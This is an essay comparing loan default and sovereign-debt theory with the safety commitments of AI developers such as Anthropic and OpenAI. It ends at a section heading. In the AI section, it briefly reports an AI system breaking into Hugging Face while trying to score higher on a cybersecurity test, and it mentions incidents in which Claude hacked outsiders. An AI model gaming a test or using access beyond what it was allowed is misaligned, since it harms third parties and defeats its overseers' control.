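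Suppose bank records reveal a loss of income for 60 percent of these above-water defaulters. The other 40 percent had troubles that don't appear as lost income, such as a large medical bill. Now suppose that 57 percent of underwater defaulters had a visible loss, compared with 10 percent of all underwater borrowers. A researcher who called every default without a visible loss strategic would put the strategic share at 43 percent. But if hardship had caused every one of these defaults, only 60 percent of them would have come with a visible loss anyway. Let U be the figure for underwater defaulters, P the figure for above-water defaulters and A the figure for all underwater borrowers. The share of underwater defaults that required some hardship is then

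**(U − A) / (P − A)**

which here is (57 − 10) / (60 − 10), or 94 percent. That leaves 6 percent strategic.

These inputs are invented, but Ganong and Noel also found 6 percent, using the average change in income. Before default, underwater borrowers' income fell almost as sharply as that of above-water borrowers. They then used regional differences in house prices to estimate how many of the other defaults would have happened if the homes had kept their value. Hardship alone was enough to cause 70 percent of underwater defaults, and the remaining 24 percent required both hardship and a home worth less than the loan.

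| Source | Evidence | Which defaults count as strategic | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiso and colleagues | Opinions of acquaintances | Those by people who seemed able to pay | 26–35% |
| Experian and Oliver Wyman | Credit records | Those by people who kept up their other debts | 17% |
| Gerardi and colleagues | Household budgets | Those by people who could pay without spending less | 38% |
| Ganong and Noel | Bank and mortgage records | Those that needed no hardship, among underwater borrowers | 6% |

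The gap between these studies seems to come mainly from their different comparison groups, though they also cover different borrowers and years. When Ganong and Noel applied their method to the survey that Gerardi and colleagues had used, they again found little strategic default.

Figures in the 2017 online appendix to *Can't Pay or Won't Pay?* point the same way. Counting savings as well as income, about 53 percent of defaulters who owed more than 90 percent of their home's value could have paid. So could 43 percent of those who owed less, and most of them would have done better to sell the house than to lose it. Under another test, a mortgage is affordable if payments take less than 43 percent of adjusted income. By that measure, 47 percent of the first group and 57 percent of the second could have paid, so default looks more strategic in the group with less reason to walk away. These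 differences are imprecise because there were only 196 defaulters in all, but the figures still show that a budget that seems to cover the mortgage is weak evidence that a default was a choice.

The 6 percent figure is narrow because Ganong and Noel call a default "strategic" only if falling house prices alone caused it. They classify every other cause as a "life event", including defaulting to qualify for easier loan terms, which is strategic in the sense used here. They cite a mortgage company that began offering generous terms to borrowers in default, and new defaults rose by 10 percent. Some of the 24 percent who had both problems may have been able to pay with an effort but decided that the house wasn't worth it. Others may have been unable to keep paying, and an underwater owner can't clear the debt by selling.

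Even so, far fewer people walked away than a simple calculation would predict. In a standard model that Ganong and Noel tested, borrowers who owe more than about 120 percent of their home's value start to default without any loss of income. Real borrowers showed little sign of this until they owed more than 200 percent. To make the model fit, Ganong and Noel had to assume that default hurts a borrower as much as a permanent 25 percent cut in her spending. In the repayment condition, this would be a very large sanction. It might reflect damaged credit, attachment to the home or a belief that people should pay their debts. The data can't distinguish among these explanations, and a model that allows a large enough unexplained penalty can make almost any repayment look calculated.

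I wouldn't apply the 6 percent figure for mortgages to other loans. A mortgage defaulter can lose her home, whereas a customer who defaults on a $20 loan from a phone lender mainly loses the chance to borrow again. But researchers can mistake hidden hardship for a choice to default on other loans too, and in the Bolivian borrowing game, rising limits led players into debts they couldn't repay.

### Defaults that lenders forgive

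Governments' hardships are more public, since anyone can see a war or a collapse in export prices. Herschel Grossman and John Van Huyck base a theory of default on this in *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim* (1988). They observe that governments tend to default in identifiably bad times, usually default on only part of the debt, and can usually borrow again soon afterwards. From this they infer that lenders and governments both understand from the start that the country will pay less if things go badly. They call such a default excusable, and distinguish it from repudiation, which is a refusal to pay without such an excuse.

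Suppose lenders need $105 back on average for every $100 they lend a country, and good and bad harvests are equally likely. They could expect $140 after a good harvest and $70 after a bad one. The written contract may promise $140 regardless of the harvest, in which case the country defaults on half of it after each bad harvest. Lenders accept this because the extra they collect after good harvests pays for the shortfall. The loan therefore also insures the country against bad harvests, with the lender paying out first.

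A government that pays only $70 after a good harvest loses its reputation and its access to loans. In equilibrium this threat deters such underpayment, so governments sometimes default but never repudiate. Lenders have to limit the loan if the government is impatient, doesn't mind risk much or earns little on what it invests, because such a government has less to lose.

The arrangement works only if lenders can see the harvest. If they had to rely on the government's report, the government could claim a bad harvest every year and pay $70 each time. Lenders would lose $30 on every $100 and soon stop lending.

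### How often governments default in good times

If lenders forgave only defaults in bad times, and governments never repudiated, every default should begin in a bad year. Tomz and Wright (2007) tested this in *Do Countries Default in “Bad Times”?* using records from 1820 to 2004, and their test is the source of the earlier finding that more than a third of defaults began in good times. In the standard model they used for comparison, in which default partly protects a country against a fall in income, at most 15 percent of defaults begin in good times.

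Chile defaulted in 1880, when its output was more than 10 percent above trend, but kept paying in 1921, when output was more than 20 percent below trend. Across all countries, 4.3 percent of those in a deep recession began a default that year, compared with 2.3 percent of those in a strong boom. Deep recessions thus roughly double the risk of default, but most countries keep paying during them.

Tomz and Wright conclude that both excusable and inexcusable defaults probably occur. Many seemingly inexcusable defaults followed political upheavals that brought in leaders who favoured default out of opportunism or ideology. But a country can also be in trouble while its total output looks healthy, for example if its exports or tax revenues collapse or foreign lenders raise their rates.

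The trend itself is also open to dispute. Tomz and Wright used a common statistical method that fits a smooth line through a country's output in both earlier and later years. A long slump after a default pulls the line down, so output at the time of the default can look normal. In 2001 Argentina's economy was shrinking, yet one version of this method puts its output slightly above trend. Panizza (2025), in *Do countries default in bad times?*, instead compared output with a forecast based only on earlier years, which puts Argentina 7.3 percent below trend.

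Of 79 defaults between 1975 and 2020, Panizza finds that 35 or 44 percent began in good times under two versions of the usual method, 54 percent under a straight-line trend, and only 19 percent under the forecasting method. The forecasting method seems the fairest because it compares the economy's performance with what one could have expected. Its result is also close to that of a simpler check, which found that growth was above the country's average at the start of only 20 percent of defaults.

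Better measurement therefore reduces the apparent share of strategic defaults among governments, as it does among homeowners. Some of the other 80 percent may still have been avoidable, since a recession can give a government an excuse for a default it wanted anyway.

### Ecuador in 1999 and 2008

Governments that default usually say they can't pay, and creditors usually answer that they are unwilling to, as Credit Slips' *Debt and the People, Part II* (2010) describes. Ecuador defaulted in 2008 without claiming hardship, and the figures in Porzecanski's *When Bad Things Happen to Good Sovereign Debt Contracts* (2010) would have made such a claim hard to defend. The central bank held a record $6.5 billion in reserves, and the government's foreign debt was under 20 percent of GDP. Interest on the two bonds it stopped paying came to $331 million a year, or 1.9 percent of government revenue.

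Rafael Correa promised in his 2006 election campaign to refuse to pay some of Ecuador's foreign debt and spend the money on health and education. As president, he set up a commission to audit the debt, which found much of it illegitimate. In December 2008 the government defaulted on $3.2 billion of bonds.

Feibelman (2010), in *Ecuador's Sovereign Default*, finds illegitimacy a weak excuse for the default. The commission objected, for instance, that earlier governments had accepted foreign law and given up immunity from lawsuits, but these are ordinary terms for a government that borrows abroad. Ecuador also kept paying a third bond, due in 2015, and didn't formally renounce all the debts the commission had condemned. If illegitimacy had been the whole reason, one would expect the government to treat all the condemned debts alike.

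The government then offered to buy back the defaulted bonds at 35 cents on the dollar, and 91 percent of holders accepted. About $289 million of the bonds remained in the market, according to MercoPress (2009). If the government paid 35 cents on the dollar for all the bonds it bought, it retired about $2.9 billion of debt for about $1 billion and saved roughly $300 million a year in interest, enough to recover the purchase price in less than three and a half years.

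The cost is harder to estimate. Banks and international lenders mostly stayed away for the next five years, and China became Ecuador's largest foreign creditor, probably holding at least 60 percent of its foreign public debt, as LatinNews' *Economy back with a bang* reports. In June 2014 Ecuador sold $2 billion of ten-year bonds at a yield of 7.95 percent. Nine months later it had to pay 10.5 percent on a five-year bond, while Panama borrowed for ten years at under 4 percent, according to Rob Dwyer in Euromoney.

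Ecuador Times' *The default of 2008 cost the country 9041 million* reports an estimate by 20 economists, including former heads of the finance ministry and central bank. They put the cost at $9.04 billion, which they attributed to high interest on bonds sold since 2014. The estimate depends heavily on what Ecuador would have paid without the default, and its borrowing costs were already high. An extra 4 percentage points on the $2.75 billion it borrowed in 2014 and 2015 would cost $110 million a year, well below the interest it had saved. Whether the default paid off therefore depends on how much Ecuador borrowed later and how much of the extra interest one attributes to the 2008 default.

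Ecuador's previous default, in 1999, is a useful comparison because it had an obvious excuse. Oil prices had fallen, floods had damaged the country and its banks were in crisis. Creditors forgave about 40 percent of the principal with the support of the International Monetary Fund. In 2005, six years after that default, Ecuador sold bonds at 10.75 percent (Wojcik 2014, *Ecuador Returns to the Capital Markets*). Investors returned about as quickly after the default by choice, and at a lower rate.

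This fits poorly with Grossman and Van Huyck's model, in which lenders forgive the first kind of default and punish the second. But the two returns to the bond market took place under different conditions. Fortune's *Ecuador, Cyprus bond sales should set off alarm bells* (2014) describes the buyers of the 2014 bonds as desperate for yield. Larger haircuts usually lead to higher borrowing costs, and Ecuador might have paid even less without its 2008 default. One country's experience can't establish whether lenders distinguish between excuses, but it does show that a government can repudiate debt, gain a good deal at first and borrow again within six years.

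### What an excuse is worth

A borrower who defaulted because they couldn't repay is likely to default again if the same hardship returns, while one who chose to default may do so again even in good times. To predict when a borrower might default again, lenders need to know what caused the first default.

Suppose half of all borrowers pay whenever they can, and the other half are opportunistic and default in half of the years when they could pay. One year in five is bad, and nobody can pay then. A lender sees a borrower default and hears that she had a bad year.

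| What the lender can establish | Chance that she pays whenever she can | Chance that she defaults in her next good year |
|---|---|---|
| The year was bad | 50% | 25% |
| The year was good | 0% | 50% |
| Nothing | 25% | 37.5% |

If the lender can confirm that a borrower had a bad year, it learns nothing new about her from the default, because either kind of borrower would have defaulted. If it can't, her excuse doesn't help her, since an opportunistic borrower would say the same thing, and her reputation falls by half even if she is telling the truth. Honest borrowers therefore gain the most from letting lenders check their circumstances. A lender that has accepted her excuse still has to watch for the next bad year, when she will certainly default again, whatever her type.

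Actual borrowers vary more, and many keep paying through hard times. The households that cut their spending to subsistence level to keep up their mortgages gave lenders better evidence of commitment than households that paid for just as long without hardship. But a payment record doesn't show hardship, so a lender has to learn about it some other way to take it into account.

An excuse for default also needs limits that both sides know in advance. Feibelman argues that any rule for cancelling illegitimate debts has to be narrow and predictable, because lenders would otherwise refuse loans that benefit the country or charge more for them. The same applies when the excuse is hardship. A contract could name the statistic that defines a bad year, who will publish it and how far it has to fall. If the two sides leave this until after a default, each can choose the trend line that supports its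 own claim about how bad the year was.

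## Reading an AI developer's safety record as a credit history

A government bond states what the government owes and when. The safety promises of companies that develop advanced AI are much looser, since the companies mostly write them, judge when they apply and can rewrite them. Since 2023, companies have promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and hold them back until safeguards are ready. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that voluntary measures carry no penalties for noncompliance.

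Debt models can still help explain why a company keeps a promise, if whatever it gives up to do so counts as the repayment due. The companies and their critics don't make the comparison this way, so the table below is an inference from the debt models.

| In a debt market | For an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Sum due | The cost of keeping a commitment, such as a delay, lost sales or staff moved to safety work |
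| Continuation value | The value of a future in which customers, staff, investors and governments trust the company |
| Outside option | The value of the future that remains after a breach |
| Sanction | Legal penalties and other costs that don't depend on lost trust |
| Credit ladder | More capable models, which raise the stakes and usually the cost of each promise |
| Change of type | New leaders, owners or investors who care more or less about safety |

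Suppose a developer's future is worth $500 billion if people trust it and $400 billion after a breach, its discount factor β is 0.9, and no law punishes a breach. By the repayment condition, it will keep a promise that costs up to $90 billion. If its future after a breach becomes worth $480 billion, that limit falls to $18 billion. The developer would then break a $50 billion promise that it would have kept before, even though its leaders and its clean record are the same.

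In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes part of the continuation value. He writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that when they told the companies they had turned down why, those companies took more interest in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei calls this a "race to the top".

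Anthropic also has more to fall back on than it used to. It raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Once a company has the money, it no longer needs those investors to trust it, much as a country with savings abroad no longer needs its lenders. According to the same report, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping to develop them. If AI does more of the research, a company has less to fear from researchers who refuse to work for it.

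A listing can also strengthen discipline. Huxiu's *Anthropic：嘴上安全，心里生意？* (2026), a Chinese profile of the company, reports that people close to the matter argue a listed Anthropic would face stricter disclosure rules and more outside scrutiny. Still, new shareholders may want different things from the old ones. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can remove a majority of the board if safety and profit conflict. This power protects the company's type only if the trustees are willing to use it.

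A company's type can also change because people leave. According to Huxiu, Amodei led seven of Anthropic's other founders out of OpenAI in 2020 because he thought OpenAI paid too little attention to safety. OpenAI kept its name and its record, but anyone who relied on that record afterwards was partly judging people who had left.

### Promises that cost little

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic was supposed to introduce stricter safeguards. The policy grouped these into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In its announcement of the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) reports that it activated the ASL-3 safeguards for relevant models in May 2025. They included classifiers that check what users ask and what the model answers to block dangerous material on chemical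 and biological weapons.

Anthropic kept this promise, and the safeguards took real work. But the company says it could introduce them alone and at reasonable cost, so a developer that cared only about its business might have done the same to reassure customers. The public benefits from the safeguards whatever the motive. Like a small repayment on a credit ladder, keeping the promise rules out a developer that ignores its promises from the start, but not one that would break an expensive promise later.

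Google and Meta were among seven companies that made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more signed later. Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked each company against them, using evidence the company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Google and Meta each scored at least 60 percent. Apple scored 13 percent, but it had signed less than six months before the cutoff.

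The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files of numbers that contain what a model has learned. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The three indicators covered cybersecurity, insider threats and limits on staff access. Eleven companies, including Meta, got none of the three points. The average was 17 percent, so the other five, including Google, must have earned about eight of their 15 possible points.

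A zero here doesn't prove a breach, because the companies had promised to protect their weights, not to publish how they did it. Publishing too much detail could help a thief, and some of the companies hardly develop models. But Wang and colleagues think companies could probably disclose more without harming their security or business. If so, the gaps look more like neglect of an easy task than refusal to do a difficult one. Borrowers sometimes miss small payments because they forget, and a company may fail to publish evidence because nobody is assigned to do it.

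High scores are hard to interpret too. A company that already paid outsiders to find security flaws would earn a point without changing anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done to meet each commitment, partly so that outsiders can tell whether the promise changed their behaviour.

### Promises rewritten before they fell due

The most demanding promise in Anthropic's original policy was to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer, if its models advanced faster than its ability to put the required safeguards in place. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment. Anthropic removed the commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

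Anthropic gives several reasons. It had hoped that clear capability thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove they were dangerous. By the time longer studies finished, more powerful models were available. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

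An executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It requires the company to publish safety goals and grade its own progress, but the goals aren't binding.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz writes that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them now consider all AI companies' safety promises worthless. Many expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but none that would interfere much with its business.

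Anthropic says openly that it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels. In debt terms, it changed the contract before the payment was due. A borrower who gives notice treats her lenders better than one who stops paying, but the lenders may still have relied on the old terms.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic was unable or unwilling to keep the promise. Perhaps no company can provide the strongest safeguards alone. But a company that couldn't meet the required standard was supposed to pause, which is always possible. Strictly speaking, Anthropic could have kept the pledge, but dropped it because pausing alone seemed to mean giving up too much or doing too little good.

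A company that cared only about safety could still drop the pledge if it believed it was safer than its rivals, which most companies would like to believe. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) gives the argument in numbers. If you think things have an 80 percent chance of going well when you build powerful AI quickly, but only 60 percent when a rival does, stopping alone is a bad bet.

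When Anthropic wrote the policy in 2023, it already recognised that one company might be unable to provide the later safeguards, and it hoped that governments would be ready to help by then. Its promise depended more on others' actions than many readers had assumed.

OpenAI explicitly allows for rivals' behaviour. In its *Preparedness Framework*, it promises not to release a model with "High" capabilities until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risks. If a model reaches the more dangerous "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. A group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's account of the framework's 2025 revision.

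In the revised framework, OpenAI also says it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). Stating this exception in advance is better than looking for an excuse after a breach, but it weakens the promise when a rival behaves recklessly, which is when the public may most want OpenAI to be careful. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the document isn't much of a commitment and that OpenAI hasn't worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

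Google could face the same pressure. Anthropic says that Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, adopted a broadly similar framework within months of Anthropic's 2023 policy. Semafor reports that DeepMind's chief executive has since suggested, like Amodei, that no single company can slow down without help from regulators. If Google's leaders believe this, they would be no more likely than Anthropic was to keep a costly promise to slow down alone.

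### Costs that developers have accepted

Anthropic has sometimes accepted losses to keep its limits on how its models are used. It asked the Pentagon to promise in writing not to use its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and threatened to list the company as a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic gave up a $200 million contract, according to Huxiu. The contract was worth only about 2 percent of Anthropic's $9 billion annualised revenue at the end of 2025. But the threatened listing could have cost far more, so Anthropic's decision is stronger evidence of its commitment to those limits than the contract's value alone suggests.

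OpenAI has slowed down too. In July 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a security breach at the AI company Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An AI system had broken in while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. In September OpenAI also ruled out listing its shares in 2026. According to Huxiu, Altman called a listing unwise while work on safety and alignment (making an AI system's behaviour match what people intend) was unfinished. Both decisions could be expensive, but any company might stop to examine its security after such a breach, and there can be financial reasons to postpone a listing.

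On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic announced a delay that its policy hadn't clearly required. It postponed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its existing products stayed on sale. The company wanted better alignment and stronger protection for its model weights, and would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

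Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and considers it slightly low. Anthropic's other research and development continues during the delay.

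Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the coming acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

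Some critics think these steps are far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he needs to stop. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, raised a different problem when companies temporarily slowed down earlier in the autumn, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions to slow down.

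The two-to-three-day estimate measures the delay in dangerous capabilities, not the cost to Anthropic. The company could lose important customers if a rival released a better model during those six weeks, even if the danger arrived almost as soon. But the six-week delay might have cost it very little. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that employees would probably expose such a deception.

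Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News. The rise may have had other causes, but shareholders didn't seem to expect a large loss. If they thought the delay would make the company more trustworthy and therefore more valuable, an opportunistic developer would also have had a reason to announce it.

### What would tell the types apart

In the debt models, a commitment type always repays, which is what lenders want. For AI, keeping to the letter of a promise matters less than putting safety ahead of the company's own advantage. A developer that puts safety first might revise a promise because it no longer makes anyone safer, but an opportunistic developer might make the same revision and give the same explanation.

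Suppose an outsider thinks Anthropic is equally likely to put safety first or to be opportunistic. She gives a safety-first company a 40 percent chance of dropping the pause pledge, and an opportunistic one a 90 percent chance. The change in February then lowers her belief that Anthropic puts safety first from 50 to 31 percent. If she gives a safety-first company a 90 percent chance of delaying its next model, and an opportunistic one a 60 percent chance, the November delay raises that belief to 40 percent.

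Someone who thinks a safety-first company would never have dropped the pledge puts the probability that Anthropic is one at zero in February, and no later delay changes that. Someone who thinks either kind of company would have dropped it stays at 50 percent in February and rises to 60 in November. The probabilities are invented, but they show how people can agree on what Anthropic did and still disagree about whether to trust it, mainly because they disagree about what a trustworthy company would have done.

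The race to the top makes a safety record harder to interpret. If responsible conduct attracts recruits and customers, an opportunistic company will behave responsibly too. Stronger rewards make good conduct more reliable while they last, but less informative about the company's character. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange in which Amodei lists costly choices Anthropic has made and acknowledges that critics could find an ulterior motive for each.

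Statements of support reveal even less. In September 2026, Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Within hours, Altman and Elon Musk had publicly agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right, according to Huxiu. None of them had to delay anything to say so. Publishing a safety framework also becomes weak evidence once the law requires it.

A more informative test would be a long delay while a rival was taking the company's customers, with evidence that the delayed model had been ready. It would be better still if the company had kept its reason quiet and outsiders learned it only later, because then publicity couldn't have been the motive. Refusing the Pentagon partly fits this description, since it risked losing a government's trust. But the refusal was also very public and could attract customers and staff who shared the company's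 objections.

Outsiders might learn something about a company from its investments before it breaks a promise, as they do from a government's heavy borrowing in Fourakis's model. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin made a similar argument about Anthropic in October, citing $500 billion in deals for computing power and heavy spending on using AI to do AI research. Amodei replied that this was ordinary business. His reply has some merit, because a safety-first company that believes it must lead the field would also buy a great deal of computing power. The share of that power a company gives to safety could be more informative, especially if the share holds up when computing power is scarce.

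Good conduct could also end abruptly. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post doubts that Amodei would fake a pause now, because Anthropic would lose trust for very minor gains, but thinks this could change within a few months of superintelligence. Like the borrower about to take her last loan, a company that expects to hold a decisive advantage soon has little reason to protect its reputation, so its earlier restraint would be a poor guide to what it does then.

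### Where the comparison breaks down

A borrower normally needs her lender's consent to change her repayment schedule, whereas AI developers can change their own policies and often do. Anthropic's version history and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) together show eight versions of the policy between September 2023 and May 2026. Some revision is sensible, since language models were mostly chat programs when the first version was written, and they now write software and act on their own. But if a company can replace any promise before it becomes hard to keep, it can have a perfect record without ever having passed a difficult test.

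Outsiders also often can't tell when an AI developer's promise has fallen due. A lender knows the date and amount of each repayment, but a developer may have to decide from ambiguous tests whether its own model has crossed the threshold that triggers the promise. Even a developer that means to keep its word will be tempted to interpret the results in its own favor.

No single lender can cut a developer off. If some customers leave after a breach, others may stay because the product is good. Customers may also want different things, whereas no lender in a credit market penalises a borrower for repaying. The Pentagon threatened to punish Anthropic for insisting on its limits, while other customers might have punished it for giving them up.

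How much a developer loses by keeping a promise also depends on what other developers do. A six-week delay sets it back little if everyone waits, and perhaps a great deal if nobody else does. A company might therefore keep its promises for years and then abandon them after a rival's breakthrough, even though its character hasn't changed. A borrower's neighbours can influence whether she repays, as they did in Krishna, but they don't usually increase the sum she owes.

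The damage may also be irreversible. A lender who makes 100 loans can charge enough interest to cover five defaults, and learns something from each. Nobody can charge a developer enough to cover a catastrophe that kills a large number of people, and there may be no later opportunity to apply the lesson. Many of the victims would never have chosen to trust the company. A lender can accept a 5 percent chance of default, but the same chance of such a catastrophe would be intolerable.

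Finally, there are very few cases to learn from. Carlson could study more than 300,000 loans from one lender, while only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI, and each has faced few tests that required a sacrifice. There is also no agreed list of those tests. Calvin's nine criticisms of Anthropic include the abandoned pause pledge, a letter to Congress that played down incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei responds with a list that includes support for California's AI safety law, strict filters against biological weapons and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He concedes that Anthropic handled some of the episodes on Calvin's list badly, but defends the policy changes as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic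 sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

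## What lenders add to a good record, and the counterparts for AI commitments

Borrowers' records are often as hard to interpret as an AI developer's, and lenders seldom rely on the record alone. They add loan terms that make default cost more or keep the debt small, and some check how the borrower uses the money.

### Six safeguards

A default would cost the market trader $900 in lost credit and $100 in sanctions, so she will repay at most $1,000 and will default if she owes $1,500.

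Collateral makes default more costly for the borrower. If the lender can take a delivery cart worth $600 to her, default costs her $1,600, so she repays the $1,500. The threat depends on what the cart is worth to her, so it can work even if the lender would get little at auction. But collateral can lose value while the debt stays the same, as American houses did after 2006.

An exposure limit caps the sum due. A limit of $1,000 would be enough if the lender knew all the numbers, but a limit of $500 leaves room for error and reduces the loss if the borrower defaults anyway. The limit has to apply to customers with perfect records too, but a credit ladder raises it for exactly those customers.

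Instalments help if they stop the borrower from holding much of the lender's money at once. Suppose the trader sells $600 of goods a month for three months and owes $1,500. If the whole debt is due at the end, she has sold everything by then and saves $1,500 by defaulting. If she pays $500 a month and the lender can take her unsold stock when she stops, defaulting in the first month saves her $1,500 but costs her $1,200 in later sales. She gains only $300, and would gain at most $500 by defaulting in a later month. If the lender couldn't take the stock, she would gain the full $1,500 by defaulting in the first month.

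*Gradual Repayment with Sequential Financing in Microfinance* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and Sengupta, 2010) builds a model on the idea that the temptation to default should be spread fairly evenly over time. In the model, gradual repayment can improve efficiency when a project earns its returns gradually.

The repayment crisis in Krishna gives a rough idea of how much instalments can matter. Because they paid weekly, Spandana's customers probably owed only about half of their loans on average when the crisis began. Of these customers, 43 percent eventually repaid in full, compared with fewer than 20 percent of those who had just started a loan. If every loan had been due in a single payment, repayment might have been closer to the lower figure. This is only a guess, because women near the end of a loan also had the prospect of a new one as a reason to repay.

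A covenant is a clause that lets the lender act before the debt falls due, for example by demanding early repayment if the borrower takes on other debts. It has to take effect while the borrower is still willing to repay. If a rival lender raises the trader's outside option from $1,000 to $1,500, the most she will repay falls to $550, and a lender who then demands the $900 she owes will get nothing. A covenant tied to an earlier sign, such as her first enquiry to the rival, gives the lender a chance to reduce the debt while she still needs the credit.

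Under a cross-default clause, a default on one loan counts as a default on others. Suppose the trader has two lenders and would lose $500 by defaulting on either. If she owes them $700 and $200, she defaults on the first and pays the second. With cross-default clauses, any default costs her $1,000, so she pays both. But the clauses backfire if she owes $900 and $300. The $1,200 she owes is more than the $1,000 she would lose, so she defaults on both lenders instead of only the first.

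### When a good record isn't enough

Monitoring, the sixth safeguard, reveals choices that a payment record doesn't show. In Diamond's earlier model, lenders find out that a borrower has gambled only if the gamble fails. *Monitoring and Reputation* (Diamond 1991) adds a bank that can pay a cost, C, to monitor the borrower. Monitoring catches a gambler with probability P. The bank can monitor before lending and refuse the loan, or monitor after lending and use a covenant to get its money back early. Either way, a borrower caught gambling earns nothing from the project and gets no more loans.

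A gamble now pays off only if the bank misses it and the project succeeds, which happens with probability Π(1 − P). A chooser therefore plays safe when

**R − V ≤ (G − Π(1 − P)B) / (1 − Π(1 − P))**

With the earlier numbers, the right side is 0.80 without monitoring. If the bank catches half of all gamblers, it rises to about 1.07.

Suppose a chooser has a long clean record but a discount factor β of only 0.7, which makes it too impatient to play safe for its reputation alone. One in ten borrowers with such records is a chooser and the rest are safe-only. Monitoring costs 2 cents, so a monitored borrower owes $1.12. Playing safe is then worth 26.7 cents to the chooser and gambling 16.7 cents, so it plays safe. Without monitoring, gambling on the same terms would be worth 33.3 cents. Monitoring also benefits safe borrowers, because lenders who did not monitor would expect choosers to gamble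 and would charge everyone about $1.16.

Diamond finds that borrowers with middling ratings rely most on banks. Top-rated borrowers have so much to lose that reputation alone keeps them careful, so they can sell debt directly to investors who don't monitor them. For the lowest-rated borrowers, a clean record is worth so little that the risk of getting caught doesn't deter them. Monitoring can still screen some of them out, but it may not be worth the cost, and many get no credit. A new borrower typically starts with a bank and moves to unmonitored debt once it has a good record.

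An established chooser may have to go back to bank monitoring. Suppose it has a β of 0.8 and plays safe without monitoring, and the riskless return rises from 10 to 14 percent. Its clean record, worth 40 cents before, would be worth only 24 cents if it kept playing safe. The amount it owes minus the value of its record (R − V) is then 0.90, above the threshold of 0.80, so it gambles. If a bank monitors it, it owes $1.16 and its record is worth 16 cents, but R − V is 1.00, below the monitored threshold of 1.07, so it plays safe. Lower profits on all projects have the same effect. In both cases, highly rated borrowers need monitoring again because their future is worth less, although their records are as good as before.

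Diamond's model therefore predicts that when rates are high or prospects poor, banks will make a larger share of new loans and lend to safer customers. This could look like panicking bankers turning weaker borrowers away. Diamond warns that limits on the interest banks could pay depositors complicate any test of the prediction on American data from before 1986.

Monitoring can also weaken a borrower's incentive to protect its reputation. If a bank can catch nearly every gambler cheaply, it can safely lend even to a known chooser, as long as it keeps watching. In the forty-loan example, a clean record is worth 34 cents after the first loan. A known chooser who could always borrow at $1.12 under a bank's supervision would have prospects worth 32 cents. A newcomer caught gambling would still lose the current loan, but would give up only 2 cents of future value instead of 34. AI developers' incentive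 to keep their commitments could weaken in the same way if the only consequence of a breach were closer supervision.

### Four layers that the companies run themselves

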